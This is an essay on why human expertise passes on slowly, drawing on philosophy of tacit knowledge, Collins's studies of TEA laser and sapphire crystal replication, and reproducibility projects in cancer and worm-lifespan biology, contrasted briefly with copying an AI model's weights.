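# The slow transfer of human expertise, and how it compares with copying an AI model

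## What it takes to pass on expertise

Expertise is the ability to do a type of task well and reliably, such as removing a gallbladder, aligning a laser or running a production line. Most people learn it from someone who already has it, partly by reading but mostly by watching, practising and being corrected. For demanding work, this takes months or years. Two bodies of research bear on why it takes so long. Sociologists of science have followed researchers trying to reproduce one another's apparatus and results. Economists have studied what firms and workers spend on training, and on moving a technology from one site to another.

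Both fields sort knowledge by whether it can be passed on without the person who holds it. Explicit knowledge consists of words, symbols or files, so people can store it and send it to strangers. Tacit knowledge is what a person can do or judge but has not put, and perhaps cannot put, into words, formulas or diagrams. Codification means turning tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge. Philosophers, sociologists and economists disagree about how much of an expert's skill codification can capture, and at what cost.

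### Knowing how and knowing that

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) framed the modern debate by separating knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. He rejected the doctrine that an action is intelligent only because the agent first considers some true proposition and then acts on it. He imagined a strong chess player who tells a weak one every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The weak player memorises them all but may still play badly, because he has to recognise which maxim fits the position and see how to apply it. A further maxim about applying maxims would raise the same difficulty again.

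Ryle thought written rules help the half-trained, as banisters help toddlers, but a good player no longer thinks of them. In his view, skill comes from exercises, with criticism and example. He distinguished this training from drill, which produces blind habits like a circus seal's, whereas a trained person can judge and correct his own performance. In a later book, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, he added that a teacher can impart a truth more or less suddenly but can instil a procedure only gradually.

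Some philosophers reject the distinction between knowing how and knowing that. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that a swimmer knows how to swim by knowing, of some way of swimming, that it is a way he could swim. The obvious objection is that a non-swimmer can believe an instructor who points to a swimmer and correctly says "you could swim like that", yet still not know how to swim. Defenders reply that he knows the right proposition in an observational form, while the swimmer knows it in a practical form. Critics find this practical form obscure, or suspect that it is just know-how under another name. The dispute matters less for teaching than one might expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of Stanley and Williamson's view on which mastering the practical form takes time and practice, so the learner needs practice on either theory.

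### Polanyi and the bicycle

The term "tacit knowledge" goes back to Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. Polanyi, in *The Tacit Dimension*, starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Riding a bicycle was one of his favourite examples. A cyclist who begins to tip to one side steers towards that side, and the resulting curve brings the machine upright. Polanyi even wrote out the rule. For an angle of imbalance α and a speed v, the radius r of the curve should follow

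r ∝ v² / α

so that at double the speed a curve four times as wide corrects the same lean. Cyclists obey this rule without knowing it, and a beginner who learns the formula by heart will still fall off.

Polanyi's explanation is that we know some things by attending to them, and others only by relying on them while we attend to something else. A carpenter driving a nail watches the nail and is aware of the hammer in his hand only in the background. Polanyi argued that if the carpenter shifts his whole attention to his hand, it loses the meaning it had as part of the stroke. This would explain why experts often give poor accounts of what they do. Polanyi thought such things could still be uncovered, for example by a motion study that identifies some of the muscular acts in a skill, though the performer could carry them out long before anyone could name them.

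Polanyi's stronger claim was that formulas and maps mean nothing without the tacit abilities of the person using them. Kimble, in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, contrasts this with the version popularized by the management scholar Ikujiro Nonaka, in which tacit and explicit knowledge are two separate stocks and a firm can convert one into the other. On Nonaka's view, a company can hope to extract what its experts know and hand it to newcomers in a document, but Polanyi's view implies that the document will help only newcomers who already have a good deal of skill.

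### What passes by personal contact

Philosophers' examples show that some knowledge resists telling, without showing how much of a working skill is like that. The sociologist Harry Collins went to look. He began in 1970 with physicists who were trying to copy a new laser, expecting to study the transmission of information, and concluded, as he told Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), that science is more like learning a language. After a later study of measurements on sapphire crystals, Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, listed five kinds of knowledge that one scientist can pick up by visiting another's laboratory:

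- Concealed knowledge: the expert keeps back a trick of the trade, or a journal has no room for it. Published reports seldom mention, for instance, how good a vacuum the experimenters settled for in their trial runs.
- Mismatched salience: expert and learner have their minds on different variables, so the expert does not think to mention what the learner does not think to ask. One physicist told Collins of a detector builder who might forget to say that his technician always weighs down the glued parts with a copy of *Physical Review*.
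- Ostensive knowledge: showing works where words and pictures fail. No vocabulary exists for exactly how much grease to leave on a thread.
- Unrecognised knowledge: the expert does something important without realising that it matters, and the learner copies the habit. Stradivari's apprentices took over his varnish centuries before anyone understood what it contributed.
- Uncognizable knowledge: people do something without knowing how they do it, and others acquire it by unconscious imitation. Forming acceptable sentences in one's native language is the standard case.

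Only the last of these looks like a permanent barrier, and reductionists dispute even that, because they expect physics and chemistry to explain every human ability some day. Different remedies work for the others. Personal contact makes concealed, mismatched and ostensive knowledge obvious to the learner. Better science makes it possible to describe unrecognised knowledge in a paper. Even before a skill is well understood, it can spread from person to person until a whole community has it, as a language does. Engineers can also build a procedure into a device, so that its users no longer need the skill.

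Learners also need some idea of how hard the task is. Collins remarks that someone who believed cycling took a minute to learn would fall off for a few minutes and then start to doubt that anyone could ride.

In a 2010 book, Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds: relational, which people could put into words with more effort; somatic, which depends on the human body and brain; and collective, which he locates in society. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, doubts the first and last of these categories. He objects that relational knowledge is perfectly explicit to the person who has it, and that the other person is simply ignorant of it. He also argues that if people can pick up the social cues for how to behave, someone could arguably spell out those cues and program them into a machine. Collins denies this. Taber's objection leaves open how much knowledge is tacit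 only because nobody has done the work of spelling it out.

### Codification as a choice

The economists Cowan, David and Foray (2000) pressed the same suspicion much harder in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, which they called a sceptical economist's guide to tacit knowledge. Their central idea, in Kimble's account, is the codebook, an authorised dictionary or set of standards that members of a group use to read its documents. If a codebook exists and people consult it, the knowledge is already codified. They set aside knowledge that cannot be put into words at all as "not very interesting". They focus on the knowledge in between, which nobody appears to have written down but somebody could.

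Cowan and colleagues argue that observers mistake written knowledge for tacit knowledge. A research group may know its textbooks so well that nobody opens them. To a visitor, the group seems to rely on unspoken know-how, though its members would consult the textbooks if a dispute arose. Cowan and colleagues think many of the studies said to prove the importance of tacit knowledge made this mistake. Other groups have no codebook because their members have never disagreed enough to want one. Whether anyone then writes one depends on the costs and benefits people see in doing so.

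Writing expertise down can take a lot of work, because someone has to devise the concepts and vocabulary, produce the text, and then keep it consistent as the practice changes. The main benefit is that each further copy costs almost nothing. Firms also have a reason to leave expertise unwritten, because a rival can imitate a written method more easily than an employee's unwritten skill.

Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, measures the difficulty of passing on information only by its cost. The economist Kenneth Arrow had observed in 1962 that this cost is often very low. *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (von Hippel, 1994) coined the term "sticky" for information that costs a lot to pass on. Stickiness is the extra spending needed to move a piece of information to a given place in a form that a given person can use. Information can be sticky because it is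 tacit, because the learner lacks the background to use it, because its owner charges for access, or because there is too much of it to send.

Even explicit information can be hard to transfer when there is a lot of it. Tyre and von Hippel studied how engineers diagnosed 27 failures in machines that assemble circuit boards. The engineers drove two or three hours between their laboratory and the factory, and work on a problem moved between the two sites about twice on average. No single fact they needed from the factory was hard to send. But they could not tell which facts mattered without experimenting at the factory, and sending everything that might matter would have meant moving practically the whole factory environment to the laboratory.

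An owner can pay to make information less sticky, and the incentive grows with use: if the same information will be wanted n times, von Hippel reasons, the incentive is n times as strong. A line of arithmetic makes the choice plain. Let codification cost F once, and let each learner then cost c, where teaching in person would cost t. Codification pays when

n (t − c) > F

Makers of custom chips had good reason to record their expertise, because every customer who wanted a special circuit needed the same knowledge of what the manufacturing process allowed. The makers put that knowledge into design software and let customers design their own circuits. A skill that only three people a decade want to learn isn't worth that effort, and will probably go unrecorded even if the people who have it could easily describe it.

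### A limit of minds or a matter of price

If the economists are right about most expertise, it passes on slowly largely because nobody has found it worth the money to write it down. More money, or cheaper ways of recording what experts do, should speed up the transfer, and a retiring master could leave nearly everything behind on paper. If Ryle and Polanyi are right, each learner will still have to build part of the skill by practice, however much is spent on documents. The most telling evidence would come from skills that people badly wanted to write down, and had the means to, but could still pass on only in person.

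Cowan and colleagues' price argument sets aside knowledge that cannot be articulated, so it cannot show that there is little of it. *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?* (Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall, 2002) objects that any discussion of codification has to separate knowledge about the world from skill, and that writing a body of knowledge down rarely preserves all of it. Kimble reports an example at Xerox, whose early knowledge-management projects recorded how the company thought its people worked and ignored what they had learned on the job, which later proved vital. Paul Duguid raised a problem of principle in 2005, the same one that Ryle's chess lesson illustrates. A codebook needs a reader who can use it, and so does a second codebook written to explain the first.

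The argument that human minds set the limit has its own weakness, because much of what people pass on through personal contact could be put into words. A more direct question, for example, would have brought out the copy of *Physical Review*. In any case, Collins doubts that practice has to wait for the philosophers. As long as science advances, new experiments will go through a stage when nobody fully understands them, and during that stage people will be able to pass on some of the skill only in person.

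So the cost of writing expertise down seems to explain why so much of it goes unwritten, but it doesn't explain well why Ryle's weak player keeps losing even after he is given every maxim. Ryle made this player up, so we need the cases to judge how many real learners are like him.

### Four measures

To compare a surgeon with a chip factory, we need common measures of how expertise is passed on. Time is how long the transfer takes, from the learner's start to competent work. Cost is what the transfer uses up. Much of it is teaching cost: the expert's hours and lost output, work the learner spoils, and any added risk to patients or equipment. Fidelity is how much of the expert's skill the learner acquires. If Ryle is right, we have to test it by performance, because recitation proves little. Reach is how many learners one source can serve.

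A case can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, because each depends on a different part of the process. A chess manual reaches thousands of readers within days for the price of printing, but gives them the maxims without the judgement. A child needs years to learn its native language but ends up with practically all of it, with little extra effort from adults who would be talking anyway. The chip makers' software was expensive to develop before the first customer could use it, but then served each further customer cheaply. Improving one measure can also worsen another. A master who takes on twenty apprentices instead of two has less time to watch each of them, so increasing reach may well reduce fidelity.

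A trained AI model stores what it has learned in its weights, which are numbers in a file. Running the same weights on other hardware gives a second system with the same trained abilities. Copying the weights should therefore pass on a skill almost at once, at little cost and without loss, to as many machines as are available to run them. This is the claim to test against the record of how people pass on expertise.

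## Two physics experiments that could not be copied from papers

In the early 1970s, Harry Collins visited physicists who were trying to build a gas laser. Many laboratories had tried in the late 1960s to make these lasers more powerful by running them at higher pressure. A gas laser needs an electrical discharge that spreads evenly through the gas, but above a few thousandths of atmospheric pressure, the current tends to collapse into an arc, like a small bolt of lightning.

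Early in 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced a carbon dioxide laser that worked at full atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got past about half an atmosphere. The laser sent the current across the gas instead of along the beam, in pulses too short for an arc to build up. The Canadians had first run one in early 1968, but it stayed secret for two years. Physicists soon called it the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric". The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, most of it for mirrors and instruments that a laser laboratory would have anyway. Anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

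In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the technique reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser. He found them by asking at each for the names of others. To see whether he had missed any, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, which found three laboratories, checked grant applications, which found four, and searched for papers that cited the original articles, which found one. All were already on his list. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped to bring the technique to Britain.

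The TEA laser is a good test of whether a skill has passed from one group to another, because anyone can see whether the learner's laser works. Collins told Physics Today that a working laser produced a beam strong enough to make the laboratory wall smoke. He had also planned to follow the spread of gravitational-wave detectors in the same way, but gave up when he realised that the physicists were still arguing about whether any of the detectors worked.

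### What the articles left out

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a TEA laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports. Several had tried, and they had plenty to read, since about thirteen new papers citing the original article came out every quarter. Every laboratory that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. Collins counted twelve links through which the technique spread, and in four of them someone moved to another laboratory for an extended stay. Twice he heard of people who had tried and failed to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser himself.

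Among other things, the learners didn't know how long one wire should be. A circuit diagram shows which parts to connect, but not how far apart to put them. Collins told Physics Today that someone working from the diagram would naturally stand the big, heavy capacitor on the bench and run a wire from it up to the top electrode. That wire was too long, so its inductance, the property that makes a circuit resist sudden changes in current, was too high for the laser to work. People who had seen a working laser built a complicated metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

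At first, even the experts did not fully understand how the laser worked. A spokesman for the Canadian laboratory told Collins that only his previous experience had let him see that another group's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought quite unimportant. A physicist describing the more advanced version of the laser said he had four contradictory theories of how it worked.

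*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of Collins, questions whether this counts as knowledge. If nobody knew that the lead had to be short, then the builders who got it right were only copying a design that happened to have a short lead. This is a fair objection to the word "knowledge", but it would not have helped someone whose laser didn't work. A visitor who copied the whole arrangement would still get the lead right, much as Stradivari's apprentices got his varnish right.

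The electrodes caused the opposite trouble, because the learners took too much care. For one model, the source laboratory supplied equations for the electrodes' curved shape, called a Rogowski profile, and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. The equations were correct, but one laboratory found the shape impossible to make and did not know how far it could depart from them. Another British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both groups' lasers worked. Collins estimated that cooperation between the laboratories would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

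Seeing a working laser did not guarantee that a laboratory could build one. Most laboratories needed further visits and telephone calls after their first attempts failed. One British group built what its members took to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up without finding out why.

### Secrecy, rivalry and the cost of helping

Other people deliberately withheld some of the information the learners lacked. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that you have done something, but never enough to let anyone else do it. In the laboratories Collins visited, hosts would show visitors only part of the apparatus, or would answer every question but volunteer nothing, so a visitor who did not know what to ask missed a good deal. One physicist said he told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole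 truth". Nobody in these laboratories reported an outright refusal to let a visitor in.

The British universities saw each other as rivals, and the smaller ones feared that a bigger laboratory would pick up their ideas and get ahead. When they learned from Collins's interviews who else was working on the laser, they made no new contacts. Later he deliberately told one laboratory about useful progress at another, and still nobody got in touch. Most of them went to a government defence laboratory, which Collins calls Grimbledon. He thinks it could be generous because it was too far ahead to lose anything by helping. Personal ties also mattered. Of the twelve links, six grew out of earlier exchanges of information, five out of some direct or indirect acquaintance, and only one from a letter to strangers.

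Being the source took a lot of time. Grimbledon seems to have become harder to approach as enquiries piled up. One of the inventors worked out that he had travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and said that invitations to speak had held up his development programme for a year. That is a lot of time to spend teaching others about a device that needed at most £2,000 of equipment.

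From Collins's interviews, we cannot tell how many of the failures came from secrecy and how many from knowledge that nobody could have written down. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he later conceded that a lot of what the laser builders knew was only relational, and so tacit "for no deep reason". Cowan, David and Foray suspected something similar of such studies. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, objects that Collins treats relational knowledge as the less interesting kind, even though the line between tacit and explicit is hardest to draw with secrets.

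By 1974 the journals were improving. Collins describes a new article with scale drawings, photographs, the coordinates of the electrode shape, instructions for making the special cutting tool and even manufacturers' part numbers. An American university group that set out to build a laser from it began by telephoning the authors to check that the tolerances were right. Collins published before he knew whether the group had succeeded.

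### Twenty years of doubt about sapphire

Collins's second case is harder to put down to thin publications, because the experts had written a book. Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University studied how slowly vibrations die away in very pure crystals. Physicists express this as a quality factor, or Q. Suppose a crystal vibrates f times a second, and the vibration takes a time τ to shrink to about 37 per cent of its original size. Then, in the form that *Cryogenic Mechanical Loss of GaAs/AlGaAs Crystalline Coatings* (2026) gives,

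Q = π f τ

A high Q means the crystal loses very little energy in each vibration. Designers of gravitational-wave detectors want mirrors with a high Q because it confines the mirror's own vibrations to a narrow band of frequencies, so they are less likely to mask the signal.

For about twenty years the Moscow group reported values of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth in Western Australia and Glasgow tried to match them, and until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow got above about 5 × 10⁷. The crystals that Collins saw tested vibrated about 40,000 times a second. At that frequency, the formula gives a decay time of about 53 minutes for the Russian value and less than seven for the best Western one. (Collins's article mentions ringing times of tens of years, which cannot be right for these crystals.)

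Western physicists had some reason to doubt the Russian figures. After decades of Cold War, they knew little about Russian laboratories and could not tell whether the Russians had a better technique or only better crystals. Soviet work on sapphire had begun with guidance systems for cruise missiles, and the Russians apparently let people think that their samples might be special. But there was also good reason to believe the figures. A poor support easily drains energy from a crystal and makes its Q look too low, but very little can accidentally add energy at exactly the right frequency and make it look too high. The highest careful measurement was therefore probably the most accurate.

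The main results had been in print in English since 1985, in *Systems with Small Dissipation*. In *Dissipation of Elastic Energy in Sapphire* (2002), Braginsky and Mitrofanov were still referring their American colleagues to that book.

### Three weeks of visits

In the summer of 1998, after a series of failures, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. Soon afterwards one of the Russians, whom Collins calls Checkhov, worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of Russian sapphire with the Glasgow group, who spent three weeks testing it with twenty suspensions. Their best Q was about 2 × 10⁷. When they wrote to tell him, he looked in the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had said.

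The leader of the Glasgow group, whom Collins calls Donald, still did not doubt Checkhov, though Collins remarks that in research on the paranormal, people would take such an episode almost as disproof. Donald had watched him suggest small changes to the apparatus that improved the results, and warn against others that did make them worse.

Checkhov came back in the summer of 1999 with another crystal, and the group spent 90 hours in the laboratory from one Sunday to the next. In mid-June they measured a Q of more than 10⁸, the first such measurement in the West, and then got a similar result with sapphire grown in America. By September, a Glasgow physicist who had been present for the visits had repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian there.

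Collins concludes that trust comes before successful replication as well as after it. Learners who fail will keep trying for longer if they are sure that somebody else has succeeded. Another physicist told him that building a helium–neon laser takes so much patience that you would never believe it could work unless you already knew. In his summary of the paper, Collins calls trust "an essential pre-requisite" for passing on tacit knowledge.

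The Glasgow group's trust in Checkhov was reasonable, because they had watched him predict how their apparatus would behave, which no journal article could have shown them. But trust would also have kept them working on a false result, and Collins describes a group whose trust turned out to be justified. To judge how reliable such trust is, we would also need to know about laboratories that trusted a visitor and spent years on a result that was false.

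### What the Glasgow group learned

The experimenters hang a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread around its middle and clamp the ends of the thread above it. They pump the air out of the chamber, set the crystal vibrating with an electric field, switch the field off and use a laser to follow the decay. The support and any remaining air both take energy from the crystal, so the skill lies in keeping those losses small. Collins sorted what the visits taught the Glasgow group into his five kinds of knowledge:

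| Part of the method | Glasgow before the visits | What Checkhov did | Kind of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | Pumped for about two and a half hours before every run | Pumped for half as long, and kept the best vacuum for the final measurement | Concealed, or mismatched salience |
| Length of thread | About as long as in a full-size detector | As short as possible, so that the thread was less likely to vibrate along with the crystal | Concealed, or mismatched salience |
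| Clamp | Knew from print that it mattered | Adjusted it again and again by tiny amounts | Ostensive |
| Thread | Steel piano wire | Fine Chinese silk, with polished tungsten wire held back for a final measurement | Mismatched salience, ostensive and unrecognised |
| Grease | Apiezon, a laboratory grease | Pig fat, or grease from his own skin | Mismatched salience, ostensive and unrecognised |

Collins listed no examples of uncognizable knowledge, the kind that people can acquire only by unconscious imitation. He thinks the two groups already shared so much physics that neither needed to pick up any knowledge of this kind from the other. So the only kind of knowledge that might permanently prevent people from writing a skill down played no visible part in the most famous case of this difficulty.

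Some of the other items were already in the Russians' book. It mentioned that a fatty film such as pork fat was important where the thread touched the crystal. It also had a diagram with a very short thread, but a reader could easily take that for a simplified drawing. A reader could not learn from the book how much these details mattered, or how much grease to use. Too much made the crystal wobble, and too little made the thread stick and slip. One Glasgow physicist learned to judge the amount by looking at the band of grease a thread left on the crystal. Checkhov sometimes ran the silk across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear to grease it. When the Glasgow group copied him, they found that only some people's skin produced suitable grease, and entries such as "Fred-greased Russian thread" began to appear in the laboratory notebook.

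Donald thought the main thing they had learned was patience. Before the visits, if several runs in a morning gave the same Q, they would have been tempted to accept it. Checkhov would spend days making one slight change after another before he believed such a result. Collins points out that some of this would be easy to publish. He suggests that authors report how many runs they needed before their first success and how many they need now. Readers would then be less likely to give up too early. His invented example is a group that took seventeen months and about 165 runs to succeed the first time, and now needs around seven runs for each new sample.

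### How much the two cases prove

Collins followed two techniques through a small number of laboratories and never claimed they were typical. In the 1974 paper, he says the laser was probably an unusually good example for his point, because the field was new and much of the skill was visible in the apparatus. In an older field, researchers would have picked up the corresponding skills as students and would not notice they had them.

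In the sapphire case, it is also hard to separate the effect of the visits from the effect of the crystals. The Glasgow group failed for three weeks with a poor crystal, then succeeded with a different one. The American-grown sample shows that Moscow was not the only source of good sapphire, but Collins does not report anyone in Glasgow measuring the same good crystal both before and after learning from Checkhov. So we cannot say how much of the improvement came from Checkhov's teaching. Collins attributes only part of the twenty-year delay to missing tacit knowledge.

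The best evidence against the need for personal contact comes from Australia. In July 1999, a month after Glasgow's success, an Australian group reported briefly that it had independently replicated the Russian results with a tungsten wire. *Properties of a monolithic sapphire parametric transducer*, by Locke, Tobar and Ivanov, describes how physicists at the University of Western Australia reached a room-temperature Q of 1.4 × 10⁸ with a single loop of niobium wire. The paper cites the Russian book for the importance of the surface where the wire touches the crystal, and it quantifies several of Checkhov's lessons. With a clean wire 35.5 millimetres long, the physicists measured a Q of 1.0 × 10⁷, which grease raised to 5.5 × 10⁷. With a wire two millimetres longer, they measured 1.0 × 10⁸ clean and 1.5 × 10⁸ greased. An equation for the energy lost through the wire agreed with their measurements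 and gave a best length of 37 millimetres.

Good physicists could fail for years partly because a difference of two millimetres, which nobody would think to mention, could change the answer tenfold. Once physicists had worked out what to measure, they could write down much of the skill, though Locke and colleagues still specify the grease only as "a thin layer".

The Australian result makes it hard to claim that a skill like this can be taught only in person. The visits may still have saved Glasgow a long search of its own, since Perth had also been among the laboratories that failed to match Moscow. Glasgow learned in three weeks of contact, spread over a year, what it had not learned from the book in fourteen years. Teaching this one small group took several weeks of an expert's time.

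### How a craft becomes routine

By 1974 two Canadian firms had bought the rights to versions of the TEA laser and were making them for sale. The inventors gave the firms engineers' drawings but also had to keep advising them. Physicists who only wanted the beam could now buy a laser instead of learning to build one, though only one British laboratory had done so by then, after failing to build its own.

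Amateurs now build TEA lasers at home, and Hackaday's *how about a nice cuppa tea laser* (2020) calls them "dead easy to make". These lasers use air or nitrogen instead of carbon dioxide, so the comparison with the 1970s is not quite fair. But hobbyists can now produce high-voltage discharges in gas at atmospheric pressure, which laboratories in the 1960s could not get to work.

Other laboratories first confirmed the Russian result for sapphire and then found an easier way to make such measurements. Sneddon's Glasgow doctoral thesis, *Investigations of Internal Mechanical Loss Factors of Test Mass Materials* (2001), reports a Q of 2.59 × 10⁸ for one sapphire sample, then the highest value measured outside Russia. That is about two-thirds of Moscow's best figure, though a difference between the crystals could explain the gap. *3G R&D* (2021), a report on technology for future detectors, gives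 a Q of a few times 10⁸ as an ordinary property of sapphire at room temperature.

Many laboratories no longer use the thread. They balance a thin disc on a curved surface, so that it touches its support only at a point in its centre. The centre stays still in many of the disc's vibrations, so the support takes almost no energy from them. *Progress in the measurement and reduction of thermal noise in optical coatings* (2019) describes this "gentle nodal suspension" as standard equipment in the LIGO and Virgo collaborations, which run gravitational-wave detectors in the United States and Italy. Users don't have to adjust a clamp or judge the grease. In *Mechanical Characterisation of Silicon for the ETpathfinder Test Masses* (2025), physicists set up each disc about three times and found that the results agreed to within 10 per cent. *Cryogenic Mechanical Loss of GaAs/AlGaAs Crystalline Coatings*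 describes a version in which the apparatus balances the disc before each measurement and a computer program calculates the Q.

A better design now lets a newcomer make this kind of measurement without learning what Checkhov knew about silk and pig fat, so nobody had to finish writing that knowledge down. The new method gives unreliable results for vibrations that move the centre of the disc, but an article can explain that limit in a sentence.

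The delay probably did little harm to the detectors. According to *Technology for the next gravitational wave detectors* (2016), the first and second generations had mirrors of fused silica, a very pure glass. By about 2000 the Russians had found that sapphire mirrors had drawbacks, one of which, according to Sneddon, was thermal expansion. The Japanese detector KAGRA does use sapphire mirrors, and so would CHRONOS, a planned detector. *CHRONOS Science Program* (2026) treats the crystal's high Q as established. The detector's designers have to keep the Q high after bonding the mirror to its supports, because the joints and the suspension can drain energy, as a badly greased thread did in Glasgow.

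## Failed replications in biology and psychology

The Glasgow physicists kept trying because they trusted Checkhov, and he turned out to be right. Biologists and psychologists who cannot repeat a published experiment often find it harder to decide whether to keep trying, because there may be no effect to find. The original team may have had a skill that it never wrote down. But its result may also have been wrong because of chance, a mistake or a habit of publishing only the experiments that worked, in which case more skill will not reproduce it. Or the two teams may have unknowingly studied different cells, animals or people.

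The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a report by an American expert committee, discusses all of these causes and warns that one failed replication does not refute a result. In the projects it reviewed, success rates ranged from below one in five to above three in four. If missing skill explains most of the failures, expertise is even harder to pass on than the laser example suggested, but if most of the original results were wrong, we can learn little about expertise from the failures.

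### Shaken and stirred

*Sorting Out the FACS* (2014), by William Hines, Mina Bissell and colleagues, describes a clear case of missing know-how. Two laboratories, one on each coast of the United States, were studying cells from human breast tissue. Both used a cell sorter, a machine that tells cells apart by the fluorescent labels attached to them. As far as they knew, they had the same methods, reagents and specimens. Each laboratory got consistent profiles of the cells, but the two laboratories' profiles differed.

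The researchers found the cause only when they did the work side by side. While breaking the tissue down into single cells, one laboratory stirred it and the other shook it. Both were ordinary ways of mixing, so nobody had thought to mention them. Collins calls this mismatched salience. The cause took a long time to find, but anyone can now explain it to others in a sentence.

*Hidden*, a 2024 article on gaps in research reporting, collects other details that seemed too trivial to report. The sex of a technician can change the outcome of an experiment on mice. In one case it mattered whether a flatworm laboratory had a window, apparently because the worms need sunlight to make vitamin D.

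Bissell (2013) had already argued, in *The risks of the replication drive*, that many failed replications come from inexperience. She wrote that new members of her own laboratory often needed months, and sometimes a year, to repeat its earlier experiments, even with help from colleagues and the original authors. An outsider who gives up after six months may therefore damage a careful scientist's reputation without good reason. She advised replicators to visit the original laboratory, or invite someone from it, and to pay the costs. She also suggested that the drug company Amgen, which could confirm only 11 per cent of a set of important cancer papers, might have confirmed more if it had sent people to the original laboratories.

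One of her examples shows the limits of this advice. Scientists from the biotechnology company Genentech had worked in her laboratory and knew its methods well, but they could not get the same cell colonies in their own. The two groups exchanged cells and gels and traced the problem to Genentech's cells, which the company had bought from a cell bank and which had changed over many generations.

Bissell also reported that her students had always managed to repeat the earlier results in the end. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose that an effect does not exist, and that each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of seeming to show it. The chance of at least one apparent success in k independent attempts is

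1 − 0.95ᵏ

which passes one half at the fourteenth attempt. A laboratory that keeps trying until an experiment works, and then stops, will sooner or later confirm some results that are false. Bissell's students can answer this objection if they found out what they had been doing wrong and could then get the result every time.

### A year of learning to count worms

In 2013, three American laboratories set out to make sure they had the same skills before they tested anything. Their joint project, the *Caenorhabditis* Intervention Testing Program, looks for chemicals that lengthen the lives of tiny worms, which live for about three weeks. Laboratories had argued for years about which chemicals worked.

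The method is simple. A technician puts fifty worms on a plate of agar with bacteria to eat, moves them to fresh plates on a fixed schedule, and prods them with a platinum wire to check whether they are alive. Driscoll, Sedore and colleagues (2025) report in *NIA Caenorhabditis Intervention Testing Program* that the three laboratories spent most of the first year matching their procedures. They bought agar from the same production lot, used the same model of incubator, coordinated how they sterilised their materials and agreed on when to call a worm dead. The University of Oregon quotes Patrick Phillips, one of the three leaders, as saying that they wrote "hundreds of pages" of operating procedures. Even with these procedures, scientists at the three sites still talk every week.

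Gordon Lithgow, Monica Driscoll and Phillips, who lead the project, recalled some of these conversations in *A long journey to reproducible results* (2017). They once spent an hour of a conference call on how to pick up a worm, because some batches lived a full day longer with gentler technicians. After they settled that, the laboratories' results still differed by three days. It turned out that one laboratory counted a worm's age from hatching and the others from when the egg was laid.

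The work paid off. Driscoll and colleagues have since divided up the variation in lifespan among more than 230,000 worms:

| Source of variation | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Differences between the three laboratories | 2% |
| Differences between trials, experimenters and plates within a laboratory | about 15% |
| Genetic differences between the worms | 25% |
| Differences between individual worms that nothing else explains | 59% |

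Differences between experimenters working on the same trial made up only 2.5 per cent of the variation, so technicians with the same training got nearly the same results, even in different states. Most of the remaining variation came from something that changed from plate to plate or month to month. In the project's first large report, *Impact of genetic background and experimental reproducibility on identifying chemical compounds*, Lucanic, Plummer and colleagues (2017) found that a laboratory repeating its own test a month later could get a result as different as if it had switched to another species. In one strain, whole batches either died early or lived long, with nothing in between, and the researchers could not find out why. A competent laboratory can therefore fail to repeat its own correct result.

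Not every claim replicated, even with matched procedures. Lucanic and colleagues tested ten chemicals, most of which earlier studies had reported to lengthen worms' lives. Six did so in at least one strain. The other four were each tested at only one dose and may work at another, but a technician's lack of skill is no longer a good explanation for their failure.

The project also found a convincing explanation for one failed replication. A dye called thioflavin T lengthened the worms' lives when people did the counting, but not when the worms lived on a flatbed scanner that photographed them every hour. The researchers suspected that the scanner's light was breaking down the dye. When they fitted a filter that blocked blue light, the effect came back. Another chemical, alpha-ketoglutarate, also failed on the scanner, and nobody has worked out why.

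Laboratories that share materials and a protocol but put less work into coordination can do much worse. Five research centres ran a standard test of cancer drugs on cultured cells, using the same detailed protocol and identical batches of cells and drugs. The Scientist's *Potential Causes of Irreproducibility Revealed* reports that technical differences at first kept them from getting matching results.

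### What the cancer papers left out

Ordinary journal articles contain far less detail than the procedures the worm researchers wrote for one another. Between 2013 and 2020, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology tried to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, report that they could not design a complete protocol for any of the 193 from the published article alone. Seventeen experiments needed only a few clarifications, such as catalogue numbers and how densely the cells were growing, while ten needed extensive clarification. For one of those ten, the article did not say how many cells the researchers injected into each mouse or on which days they measured the tumours.

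Almost everything on these lists is easy to write down. Journals limit the length of articles, and authors leave out what they consider routine, which fits the economists' explanation of unwritten knowledge. One team left out a test because its journal restricted the number of supplementary figures.

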